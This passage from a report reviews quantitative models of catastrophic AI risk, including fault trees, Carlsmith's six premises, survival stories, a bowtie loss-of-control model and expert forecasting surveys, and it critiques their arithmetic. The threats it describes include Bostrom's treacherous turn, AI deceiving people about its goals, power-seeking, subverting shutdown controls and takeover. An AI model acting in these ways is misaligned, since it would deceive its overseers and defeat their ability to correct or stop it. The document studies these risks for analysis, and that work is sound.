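Here a₁ is the best chance the team's technology allows, and b₁ is the difficulty of the research. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of investment costs the team c₁. Each team tries to maximise its chance of winning, provided it does not expect to lose money. Naudé and Dimitri prove that only the team with the highest a/c − b will then invest, unless there is a tie.

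In an invented example, both teams have b = 0.6 and c = 0.5, but a is 0.8 for team 1 and 0.6 for team 2. Team 1 invests one unit and has a 50 per cent chance of success. Team 2 stays out because it would expect a loss. If team 1 tries to maximise profit instead, it invests less, and team 2 can enter without expecting a loss. Each team then invests 0.3 units, which gives team 1 a 20 per cent chance of winning and team 2 a 15 per cent chance. There are now two competitors instead of one, but the chance that anyone builds AGI has fallen from 50 to 35 per cent.

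Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will seriously compete. They cite data showing that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Patents were a poor guide to the later race, since OpenAI, now a leading developer, was not among the three.

The formula for winning does not include safety. To account for safety, Naudé and Dimitri rely on a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team's score is its ability minus the safety precautions it takes. A team with ability 0.8 and precautions of 0.5 scores 0.3 and loses to a less able team with ability 0.6 and precautions of 0.2, which scores 0.4. In that model, too many teams can lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

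Naudé and Dimitri use their model to examine policies. A second prize, for an advanced system short of AGI, would encourage more investment. They expect this to improve quality, but it would also make AGI more likely and public control more urgent. They also propose a tax that rises as the AGI becomes less friendly to people. In the example with a single investor, an expected tax of 62.5 per cent or more would stop team 1 from investing.

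To set the tax, a government would need to measure how friendly the AGI was, which is part of the missing specification. It would also have to collect the tax from a company that owned a potentially world-dominating technology. The model is more useful for studying how incentives affect investment and the number of competitors. An analyst could use its results when estimating whether anyone will create a seed AI, but it cannot give the probability of a catastrophe.

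### Evidence from a silent sky

Miller (2019), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, starts from the fact that astronomers see no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space. The Great Filter, which is whatever prevents most planets from producing such a civilisation, would explain this. If the filter lies ahead of humanity, something will probably destroy us or stop us from spreading. An unfriendly AGI is a poor candidate for the filter, because after destroying its makers it would presumably spread through space itself.

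Miller therefore treats the two risks as anti-correlated and assumes that humanity faces at most one of them. He builds Bayesian models of what people should believe if they nevertheless find convincing evidence for both. He concludes that they should possibly be more optimistic than if they had evidence for only one.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the filter lies ahead, a 20 per cent chance of an unfriendly AGI and a 60 per cent chance of neither. There is an alarm for each danger, and either both alarms work perfectly or both sound all the time. If only one sounds, the alarms must be working and its danger is real. If both sound, the alarms must be faulty, because at most one danger exists, and the chance that humanity is safe from both is still 60 per cent.

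The result depends on the two false alarms having a common cause. Suppose instead that the alarms work independently, and each sounds 90 per cent of the time when its danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. If one sounds and the other stays silent, there is a 25 per cent chance that neither danger is real. If both sound, the chance falls to 14 per cent, so a second alarm is bad news. Anyone using Miller's argument therefore has to explain why the evidence for both risks might be wrong for the same reason.

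The argument assumes almost nothing about AGI except that an unfriendly one would not explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations. It can affect how worried people should be overall, but it does not help them choose a safeguard because it does not describe how an AGI would escape control.

### Mapping the disagreements

Researchers disagree about much more than the two gates that Barrett and Baum left open. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main disagreements about catastrophic risks from advanced AI and show how they affect one another. The project drew on published literature and conversations with experts, and extended an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah.

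The map begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of later progress and the effects of safety research. It ends with several kinds of failure, including takeover and loss of control. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, one of the project's articles, describes these failures as the model's main outputs. Users can also enter probabilities into the software to explore the consequences of different beliefs.

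For example, people disagree about whether advanced AI will act as an agent with its own goals. The answer affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor, which affects how likely a fast takeoff is. A sceptic could enter a low probability that AI will be such an agent and see how much the estimated risk of takeover falls. The project also covers slower progress and intelligence that is distributed across many systems without being an agent, while ASI-PATH concentrates on a self-improving AI that gains world domination.

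Another part of the map covers mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. That goal may differ from the one used in training, which is one way the goal-safety failures in ASI-PATH could arise. ASI-PATH's general categories of faulty theory and faulty implementation do not explain how a trained system might acquire the wrong goal.

An arrow on the map means that one belief is evidence for another, but it need not represent a cause. For example, an analogy with human evolution may make a fast takeoff seem more or less plausible, but changing the analogy would not slow a takeoff. An analyst looking for interventions would first need to separate the arrows that represent causes from those that represent only evidence.

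### When effects become causes

Fault trees and standard Bayesian networks are acyclic, meaning no path leads back to its starting point. To calculate a probability, the analyst begins with the variables that have no causes in the diagram and works forwards. If A depends on B and B also depends on A, the analyst cannot calculate either one first.

Many worries about AGI involve such loops. If a company relies on AI for more of its work, its staff may lose practice, and the company then has to rely on AI even more. Recursive self-improvement, the process at the centre of ASI-PATH, is also a loop, because each system helps to build the next. The tree has to reduce this process to a few events that either happen or don't.

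A single probability of takeoff can hide the most important quantity, which is how each round of self-improvement affects the next. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability. If each later round adds 80 per cent as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 50 points. If each adds 120 per cent as much, the total gain passes 50 points in the fourth round and reaches about 1,870 by the twentieth.

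Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks cannot represent feedback directly and need extensions. One common extension copies each variable for every period. Reliance on AI in 2027 then affects staff skills in 2028, which affect reliance in 2029, so no arrow goes backwards in time. Five variables over ten years become 50, and the analyst has to estimate how strongly each year affects the next.

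*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies sudden loss of control as linear and gradual loss of control as non-linear. In its sudden example, adapted from fiction, a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. The main safeguard is to halt development early, before AI systems become dangerously good at automated research. In the gradual example, companies use capable AI widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities. Because capable AI is also useful, most safeguards come later, in how society adopts it and supports people who lose their income.

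The paper gives one scenario for each risk and no probabilities. The gradual pathway it describes runs in one direction. A feedback loop could make it worse if people who lost their jobs also lost political influence, because companies could then replace other workers more easily. For non-linear risks, the paper recommends methods such as STPA, whose diagrams of commands and feedback can include loops.

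Some mathematical models are designed for feedback. In the textbook predator–prey model, x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The first equation gives the rate at which the prey population changes. Prey multiply at rate α but die when they meet predators. The second equation gives the change in predators, which multiply by eating prey and otherwise die off at rate γ. Each population affects the other, so both can rise and fall in cycles.

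In *Evolution and control of artificial superintelligence (ASI)*, Narain, Swami and colleagues (2019) studied the spread of technologies that they regard as forerunners of ASI, including robotics and automation. They assume that the history of these technologies is a guide to how ASI will spread. According to McLean and colleagues, the paper's methods include predator–prey models, models of hostility and models of diffusion (the spread of a technology among its users). McLean and colleagues also report that Narain and colleagues recommend gradual diffusion and long-term social measures to head off threats.

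Such models can help a government think about the pace of adoption, but they cannot show whether an ASI would have harmful goals. The forerunners spread because people chose to buy them, whereas an ASI that had escaped control might not depend on buyers. Biologists can estimate the four rates in the predator–prey model by counting animals over many years, but no comparable record exists for people and superintelligent systems. An analyst can therefore work out what would happen at different rates, but not which rates are realistic.

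## Turning a causal model into a probability

The AND rule for fault trees assumes that the events are independent. When they are not, each number after the first must be a conditional probability, meaning the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Leaving out the condition lowered the estimate for the housing association's false invoices from 9.2 per cent to 2.4 per cent. The association could eventually check those figures against its accounts. Nobody can check the AGI estimates that follow against similar records, and most of the numbers in them are the judgement of one person or a small team.

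### Two experts in one fault tree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, add probabilities to ASI-PATH, the fault tree in which six conditions must all hold before an ASI causes a catastrophe. They derived the probabilities themselves from the positions that Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel each took in a published disagreement.

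Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people could contain a dangerous AI in time. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because it knows people would otherwise reprogram it, and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Goertzel thinks an AI with bad values would reveal them before then, since a system less intelligent than its supervisors would struggle to keep deceiving them. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".

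Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about goals. Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is easier to build into a machine than human values. Goertzel replies that AI systems are getting better at learning complicated things, so human values may be only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts. If people get the goals wrong, Bostrom expects the AI to keep them, because it would be less likely to achieve its current goals if it changed them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might arrive at the same values, though he accepts that people might find those values abhorrent.

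| Condition | Probability if Bostrom is right | Probability if Goertzel is right | Weight given to Bostrom | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the AI's goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.905 |

The weights show how convincing Baum and colleagues found each argument. Goertzel's weight is what remains after Bostrom's is subtracted from the total. Multiplying the figures in the last column together gives a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's figures alone give 51 per cent and Goertzel's give 10 per cent.

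Equal weights give 26 per cent, almost the same as the main result, but only because Baum and colleagues favoured Goertzel on two questions and Bostrom on the other, and the effects nearly cancelled. Reversing their weights on whether an AI would improve its own goals would have lowered the estimate to 15 per cent. Reversing the weights on containment instead would have raised it only to 29 per cent, because they had allowed the two experts to differ by just 0.1 on that question.

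Averaging one condition at a time also assumes that whether a person is right about one condition is independent of whether they are right about the others. If instead one of the two people is right about everything, and each is equally likely to be that person, the estimate is the average of 51 and 10 per cent, which is about 31 per cent rather than 26.

The table omits the other three conditions in the tree because Baum and colleagues gave each a probability of 1. They admitted they had no justification for this and thought it far from certain that anyone would create a seed AI. Giving that condition a probability of 0.2 would reduce the result from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. They also accepted that both experts could be wrong, and that considering other views could move the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

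They had more confidence in the model's structure, and used it to examine confinement, which means cutting an AI off from the outside world. Strong confinement makes a containment failure less likely, but it may also keep the AI from learning what people value, which makes unsafe goals more likely. In an invented example, confinement lowers the first probability in the table from 0.51 to 0.4. If it also raises the second from 0.55 to 0.75, the risk of catastrophe rises from 25 to 27 per cent. If the second rises only to 0.6, the risk falls to 22 per cent. Whatever the true total risk is, a developer could therefore look for ways to confine an AI while still giving it plenty of information about human decisions.

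### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power over people would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. This partial specification covers the systems' abilities but not their owners, tasks or connections.

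| Premise | Probability, given the rows above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
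| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He put the third row as high as 40 per cent because developers do not directly control or understand the goals of trained systems. He went no higher because testing should expose many problems, and an AI would hide its goals only if it had a fairly specific set of incentives. The 65 per cent in the fourth row allows for smaller accidents that might prompt people to act before the damage reached a trillion dollars.

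In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising the first five figures slightly, to 75, 85, 50, 70 and 50 per cent, would roughly double the original estimate, to 10.6 per cent, and few readers could say with confidence that those numbers are worse than the originals. Carlsmith's tests with low and high values for the premises produced totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent. Drawing values at random from ranges gave a narrower spread, but Carlsmith warned that this missed some of the correlations between premises.

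Long chains of premises can also make the estimate too low. People are often reluctant to call any single claim nearly certain, so each extra premise lowers the total. Someone who gives every premise 80 per cent will arrive at 26 per cent with six premises and 11 per cent with ten. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. A reader who judges the fifth row by today's world, rather than one in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, might put it at 20 per cent and so halve the result.

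As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He also restated it as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe, and got a 95 per cent chance of avoiding it. Carlsmith recognised that these checks are weak, because he chose all the numbers himself and tried to keep them consistent.

### Starting from survival

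Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways humanity might survive and describe four:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so
- alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
- oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that sets out to destroy humanity

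They see a difficulty with each. Money and talent are pouring into AI research, and a ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals. Powerful AI might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to be almost perfect for a very long time.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The risk is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. The risk rises to 66 per cent if each chance of success is 10 per cent, and falls to one in 10,000 if each is 90 per cent.

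Cappelen and colleagues also report a risk of roughly 24 to 81 per cent for someone who gives each story between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance. The 24 per cent figure appears to be a mistake, since 0.75⁴ is about 32 per cent.

They argue that it is hard to get the risk below 5 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that AI will plateau still has to be at least 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would work if it did not. This shows what an optimist has to believe, but there may be good reasons to believe it.

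The probability also depends on their definition of the outcome, which includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. If the risk were 0.1 per cent each year, independently, the total would be about 4 per cent by 2070 and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. Two people who agreed on the annual risk could therefore publish very different totals if they chose different periods.

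### Which end to start from

The arithmetic is the same in both approaches, because each of Carlsmith's premises offers a way of surviving if it is false. The answers differ because analysts overlook different things.

The philosopher Leonard Dung argued in a commentary on the survival stories that an analyst who starts from catastrophe tends to underestimate the risk, because they will miss some routes to catastrophe, while one who starts from survival tends to overestimate it, because they will miss some ways of surviving. In an invented example, adding a fifth survival story with an even chance of success would cut the 6.25 per cent estimate to about 3 per cent, and adding a separate 3 per cent route to catastrophe would raise Carlsmith's 5 per cent to about 8 per cent. Carlsmith likewise treated the product of the six premises as a lower bound, and would have added a percentage point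 or two for catastrophes that did not fit all of them.

Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world in which many powerful AI systems have goals that conflict with human ones but keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues classify this as oversight. Dung replies that this does not help if nobody considered the case when choosing the probability for oversight. Adding a story called "other" does not solve the problem either, because an analyst has little basis for estimating the chance of something undescribed. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row has the same weakness when applied to AGI.

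Dung recommends using both methods, with the catastrophe estimate as a lower bound and the survival estimate as an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of them must be wrong. This is a useful test, but the figures are true bounds only if the analyst has judged the listed steps correctly. Someone who puts Carlsmith's third premise at 40 per cent when 10 per cent would be right has overestimated that route, so the lower bound may be too high.

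Survival may also depend on several things all going right. One reviewer of Carlsmith's report objected that Carlsmith asked how people might avoid a catastrophe instead of how they might reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. Suppose five companies each build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its system safe. The chance that all five succeed is about 59 per cent. At the top level of Cappelen and colleagues' model, one successful story is enough, so an analyst would have to include any need for joint success when estimating the chance that alignment or oversight works.

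### Loss of control as a bowtie

A preprint posted in June 2026 gives a more elaborate estimate of the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has the top event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the event, and barriers on the right are meant to limit the harm.

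The researchers chose six threats and gave each a probability. They then gave every barrier a probability of failing when needed. Each threat's contribution is its own probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its two or three barriers. The most likely values in the study's appendix give these results:

| Threat | Probability of the threat | Chance that all its barriers fail | Contribution |
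|---|---|---|---|
| AI that repeatedly improves itself | 0.15 | 0.108 | 1.6% |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | 0.110 | 2.0% |
| Deception about its goals | 0.20 | 0.135 | 2.7% |
| Goals that people can no longer correct | 0.12 | 0.124 | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown controls | 0.14 | 0.156 | 2.2% |
| Malicious use by people | 0.10 | 0.248 | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4 per cent. To allow for uncertainty, the researchers replaced each input with a triangular distribution, which has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. For deception these are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. The distributions for several of the threats extend further above the most likely value than below it, which raises the result slightly.

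The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the model 1,000 times, drawing inputs at random from these distributions. The median result was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent. They took this narrow interval as a sign that the model's output was robust under its assumptions.

### Why the interval is too narrow

The interval is narrow mainly because the simulation draws every input independently. A run with a high value for deception will usually have a middling or low value for some other threat, so the errors partly cancel. For a sum of six similar independent terms, the relative spread is about 2.4 times smaller than for one term. Running the simulation a million times would measure this spread more precisely but would not widen it.

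The study's own sensitivity test shows how much uncertainty the cancelling hides. The estimate fell to about 8.2 per cent when the researchers set all six threat probabilities to their lowest values together, and rose to 17.9 per cent when they set all six to their highest. Both results are far outside the published interval, even though every input is within its stated range.

Errors in the inputs are likely to be in the same direction. Someone who underestimates how capable AI will be in 2050 will probably also underestimate the chances of self-improvement, deception and subverted shutdown, and trust the barriers too much. Jackson and colleagues give an example from cyberattacks, where a model that is good at writing malware is also likely to be good at avoiding detection.

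Suppose instead that the inputs were perfectly correlated, so that if one was at the 95th percentile of its range, all the others were too. The ranges in the appendix would then give a 90 per cent interval of about 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, more than five times as wide as the published one. Perfect correlation is also unrealistic, so a realistic interval based on these ranges would probably be wider than the published one but narrower than this.

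Estimating the correlations properly would be a large task, because a model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be correlated. Five parameters make ten pairs, while the six threats and 17 barrier entries on the left side of the bowtie make 253. Jackson and colleagues consider this a practical reason to keep models small, and warn that estimates of the correlations can be too uncertain to be worth including. An easier approach is to raise or lower related inputs together, as the researchers did in their sensitivity test, and publish the resulting wider range beside the main result.

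### Errors that move the middle

Correlated inputs mostly widen the interval. The central estimate can also be too low, because an AI that attacks the barriers may defeat several together. The model multiplies the failure probabilities of a hardware failsafe (0.65), redundant kill switches (0.6) and limits on computing power (0.4), which gives a 0.156 probability that all three fail. If an AI able to defeat the strongest barrier could always defeat the other two, that probability would be 0.4. Making the same assumption for every threat would raise the total from 12.4 to about 38 per cent.

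Other assumptions raise the total. The researchers add the six contributions as if only one threat could occur at a time. But an AI might seek power, hide its goals and disable its off switch during a single takeover. If those three rows described the same scenario, and the analyst kept only the largest, the total would fall to about 8.3 per cent. Adding up McLean and colleagues' overlapping categories causes the same double-counting.

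Many of the inputs have weak support. The appendix often notes that there is "no direct quote" for a range and that the researchers inferred it from general remarks. One entry attributes to Carlsmith a figure of about 65 per cent for power-seeking AI resisting shutdown. Carlsmith assigns 65 per cent to two premises, but these concern whether people can build such systems and whether the systems cause a trillion dollars of damage.

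The researchers also say that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this is little reassurance because they took many of their inputs from the same experts. The estimates also don't all describe the same event. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 per cent is for existential catastrophe, while the 12.8 per cent is for loss of control, which people might survive or reverse. The outcome in the bowtie closest to Carlsmith's is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction. According to the appendix, the barriers against this outcome fail 23 per cent of the time after control is lost, which makes its overall probability about 2.9 per cent.

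### The severity score

The study also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. For each of six consequences, the researchers multiply the probability of losing control by the chance that the barriers against that consequence fail and by its severity, then add up the products. The score therefore already accounts for the 87 per cent chance that people do not lose control. The researchers describe it as the severity once people have lost control, and conclude that mitigation works in most scenarios, but their formula does not support that reading.

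Dividing 1.85 by 0.128 removes that factor and gives about 14.5, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. The appendix confirms the problem:

| Consequence | Chance that its barriers fail | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 0.225 | 8 | 1.80 |
| Social and economic breakdown | 0.275 | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 0.225 | 8 | 1.80 |
| Permanent dominance of non-human values | 0.390 | 9 | 3.51 |
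| Marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction | 0.228 | 10 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 0.275 | 10 | 2.75 |

The products add up to about 14.1, and multiplying this by 0.128 gives 1.80, close to the published score. The total can exceed ten because the formula adds the severities of several consequences that can follow from the same loss of control, so the scale used for a single harm does not apply to it.

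The published interval for the score, 1.75 to 1.96, looks too narrow. It extends about 6 per cent either side of the median, while the interval for losing control extends about 12 per cent. A product should vary at least as much, in relative terms, as any independent factor in it. The simulation may have used the same probability of losing control in every run when it calculated severity.

Without that probability, the model is much less reassuring. After a loss of control, it predicts an average of 1.6 of the six consequences, with an average severity of 8.7 out of 10. If their barriers fail independently, the chance of at least one consequence is 85 per cent, and each has a severity of at least 7. The barriers do help in the model, reducing the total severity from 52 to 14. But a government that read 1.85 as the harm to expect after losing control might spend too little on preparing for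 it.

### A probability for which system?

Even with correct arithmetic, the 12.8 per cent would be an average across all the systems people might build by 2070, because the bowtie does not specify what the AI does, who runs it or which equipment it can reach. Suppose half of the possible futures contain tightly restricted systems with a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, and the other half contain widely connected ones with a 25 per cent chance. The average is 13 per cent, but no system in either half has that risk. A regulator could not use the average to decide whether to approve a particular system, and a developer could not cite it as evidence that its product was safe.

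The average can still help with broader questions. The bowtie researchers compare their result with the one-in-a-million risk that some American and Canadian agencies treat as negligible. With every input at its lowest value, the model still gives about 4 per cent, which is 40,000 times higher. The inputs would have to be wrong by enormous factors to reverse that comparison. But the model could not support a claim that the risk was below 15 per cent, because modest changes in its assumptions raise its estimate above that level.

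Jackson and colleagues suggest looking at how models rank possible safeguards, since two models may give different estimates of the total risk but the same answer about which measure would reduce it most. In the bowtie, improving alignment techniques lowers the risk by about 10.5 per cent of its value, and improving access controls by about 4 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the layout, because alignment techniques appear as a barrier against three threats and access controls against only one. If most of the danger came from criminals using an obedient AGI, access controls could easily matter more. An analyst could test this by building a second model around misuse and checking whether the ranking changed.

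## Asking experts and forecasters

Analysts can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking people with relevant knowledge, to estimate the probabilities in a causal model instead of relying on their own judgement. Elicitation can show how much informed people disagree and remove some avoidable errors.

### How elicitation works

The organiser begins by defining the event so precisely that anyone could later tell whether it had happened. "Will the housing association's agent cause serious harm?" is too vague, but the organiser can check the accounts to answer "Before the end of next year, will the agent pay more than £1,000 to people the association does not owe?"

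The organiser then trains the judges, often with practice questions whose answers are known. Judges are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Many people are overconfident at first. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, describes asking readers for ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, about programming contests, a range of 0 to 100 was certain to contain the answer, but readers gave ranges so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the outcome.

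Next, the judges write down their estimates separately, so that the most senior person does not influence the others' answers. They usually then exchange reasons and revise their estimates before the organiser combines them.

How judges' answers are combined can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose five judges put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The mean is 15 per cent, but it depends heavily on the most worried judge. The median is 5 per cent and would stay the same if that judge's answer rose from 50 to 99 per cent. Some forecasters prefer to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and take the geometric mean, which here corresponds to a probability of about 4 per cent.

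When asked to forecast dates, respondents typically give a few pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst then has to draw a complete probability curve for each person and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

Researchers can also ask experts about the individual steps in a causal model, as they have for some cyber risk models. Jackson and colleagues warn that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates of these steps from experts. In most of the AGI exercises, respondents instead estimate the probability of the final outcome, so each has to make their own assumptions about the system and its deployment domain.

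### One set of beliefs, several numbers

Two people can agree about everything they expect to happen and still publish different probabilities. Imagine that both see an 8 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of their future while most of them survive, a 2 per cent chance of an AI disaster that kills a fifth of humanity before the rest recover, and a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction. These outcomes exclude one another. Three definitions from real surveys would produce three different answers:

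| What the question asks about | Answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 8.5% |
| More than 10 per cent of people dying within five years | 2.5% |
| Extinction | 0.5% |

The word "AGI" causes the same trouble, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-range questions. Rose Hadshar and the Institute compared the superforecasters' answers to several questions about advanced AI. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 for a system that could pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13 per cent chance that by 2070 cheap AI would fully substitute for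 human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. They gave a 3.8 per cent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year by then.

These answers are compatible if the superforecasters expected a machine to pass the tests long before it could change the economy. Some of the difference may also arise because the later survey had more respondents and offered no reward for accuracy. But quoting any one of the three figures as "the superforecasters' view of AGI" would mislead readers about the other two.

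Even when the system is precisely defined, readers can misread a forecast date that assumes the system will be built. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. Together, these medians imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), but a reader who saw only the date would probably take it to mean 50 per cent.

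The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had already missed a similar distinction. In an earlier wave, it asked what share of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and first reported the answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But someone who expected the panel to split evenly between two descriptions might be certain that progress would fall near the boundary between them. The Institute corrected the report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers objected.

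### What the surveys and tournaments found

In one of the earlier surveys that Sarma and colleagues list, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. Respondents put the chance that this would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. These labels could cover anything from lasting unemployment to extinction, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

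AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,321 answered a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the survey, report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts defends the survey method against critics in its *FAQ*.

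Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. AI researchers are a selected group too, and Sarma and colleagues note that they may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve.

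The 2022 tournament was designed to draw out more considered forecasts than a quick answer would give. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could earn rewards for accuracy and for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute still found a wide gap between the forecasts of AI experts and those of superforecasters. The table below shows the medians, along with those from two later exercises.

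| Exercise | Outcome caused by AI, by 2100 | More worried group | Less worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% (AI experts) | 2.1% (superforecasters) |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| 2023 follow-up | Existential catastrophe | 20% (chosen for their concern) | 0.12% (chosen for their scepticism) |
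| 2026 panel | More than 10% of people die within five years | 5% (all experts) | – |

The experts' figure for mass death is lower in 2026 than in 2022, but this does not show that experts have become less worried, because the later panel is larger and includes economists and policy researchers.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's newest results on risk, from a survey in May and June of that year. Members gave their forecasts assuming a particular pace of progress, which fills in a small part of the missing specification. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress.

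Experts and superforecasters disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The public's median was 35 per cent. Many respondents expected the cause to be an error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. Both have past examples to reason from, but hardly anything in history resembles the larger catastrophe. *The extinction tournament* notes that the Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades, so even that might not count as one.

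### Why discussion did not settle it

Neither group in the tournament persuaded the other. To find out why, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, in April and May 2023. They read background material, questioned one another and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

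Few of the cruxes that could be settled by 2030 would have closed much of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The two groups expected fairly similar things in the near term but differed about what would follow. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were surprisingly close, with the sceptics giving a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm could come. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a claim of disaster within decades needed strong evidence. The concerned group thought that a system more capable than people was itself good reason to expect trouble.

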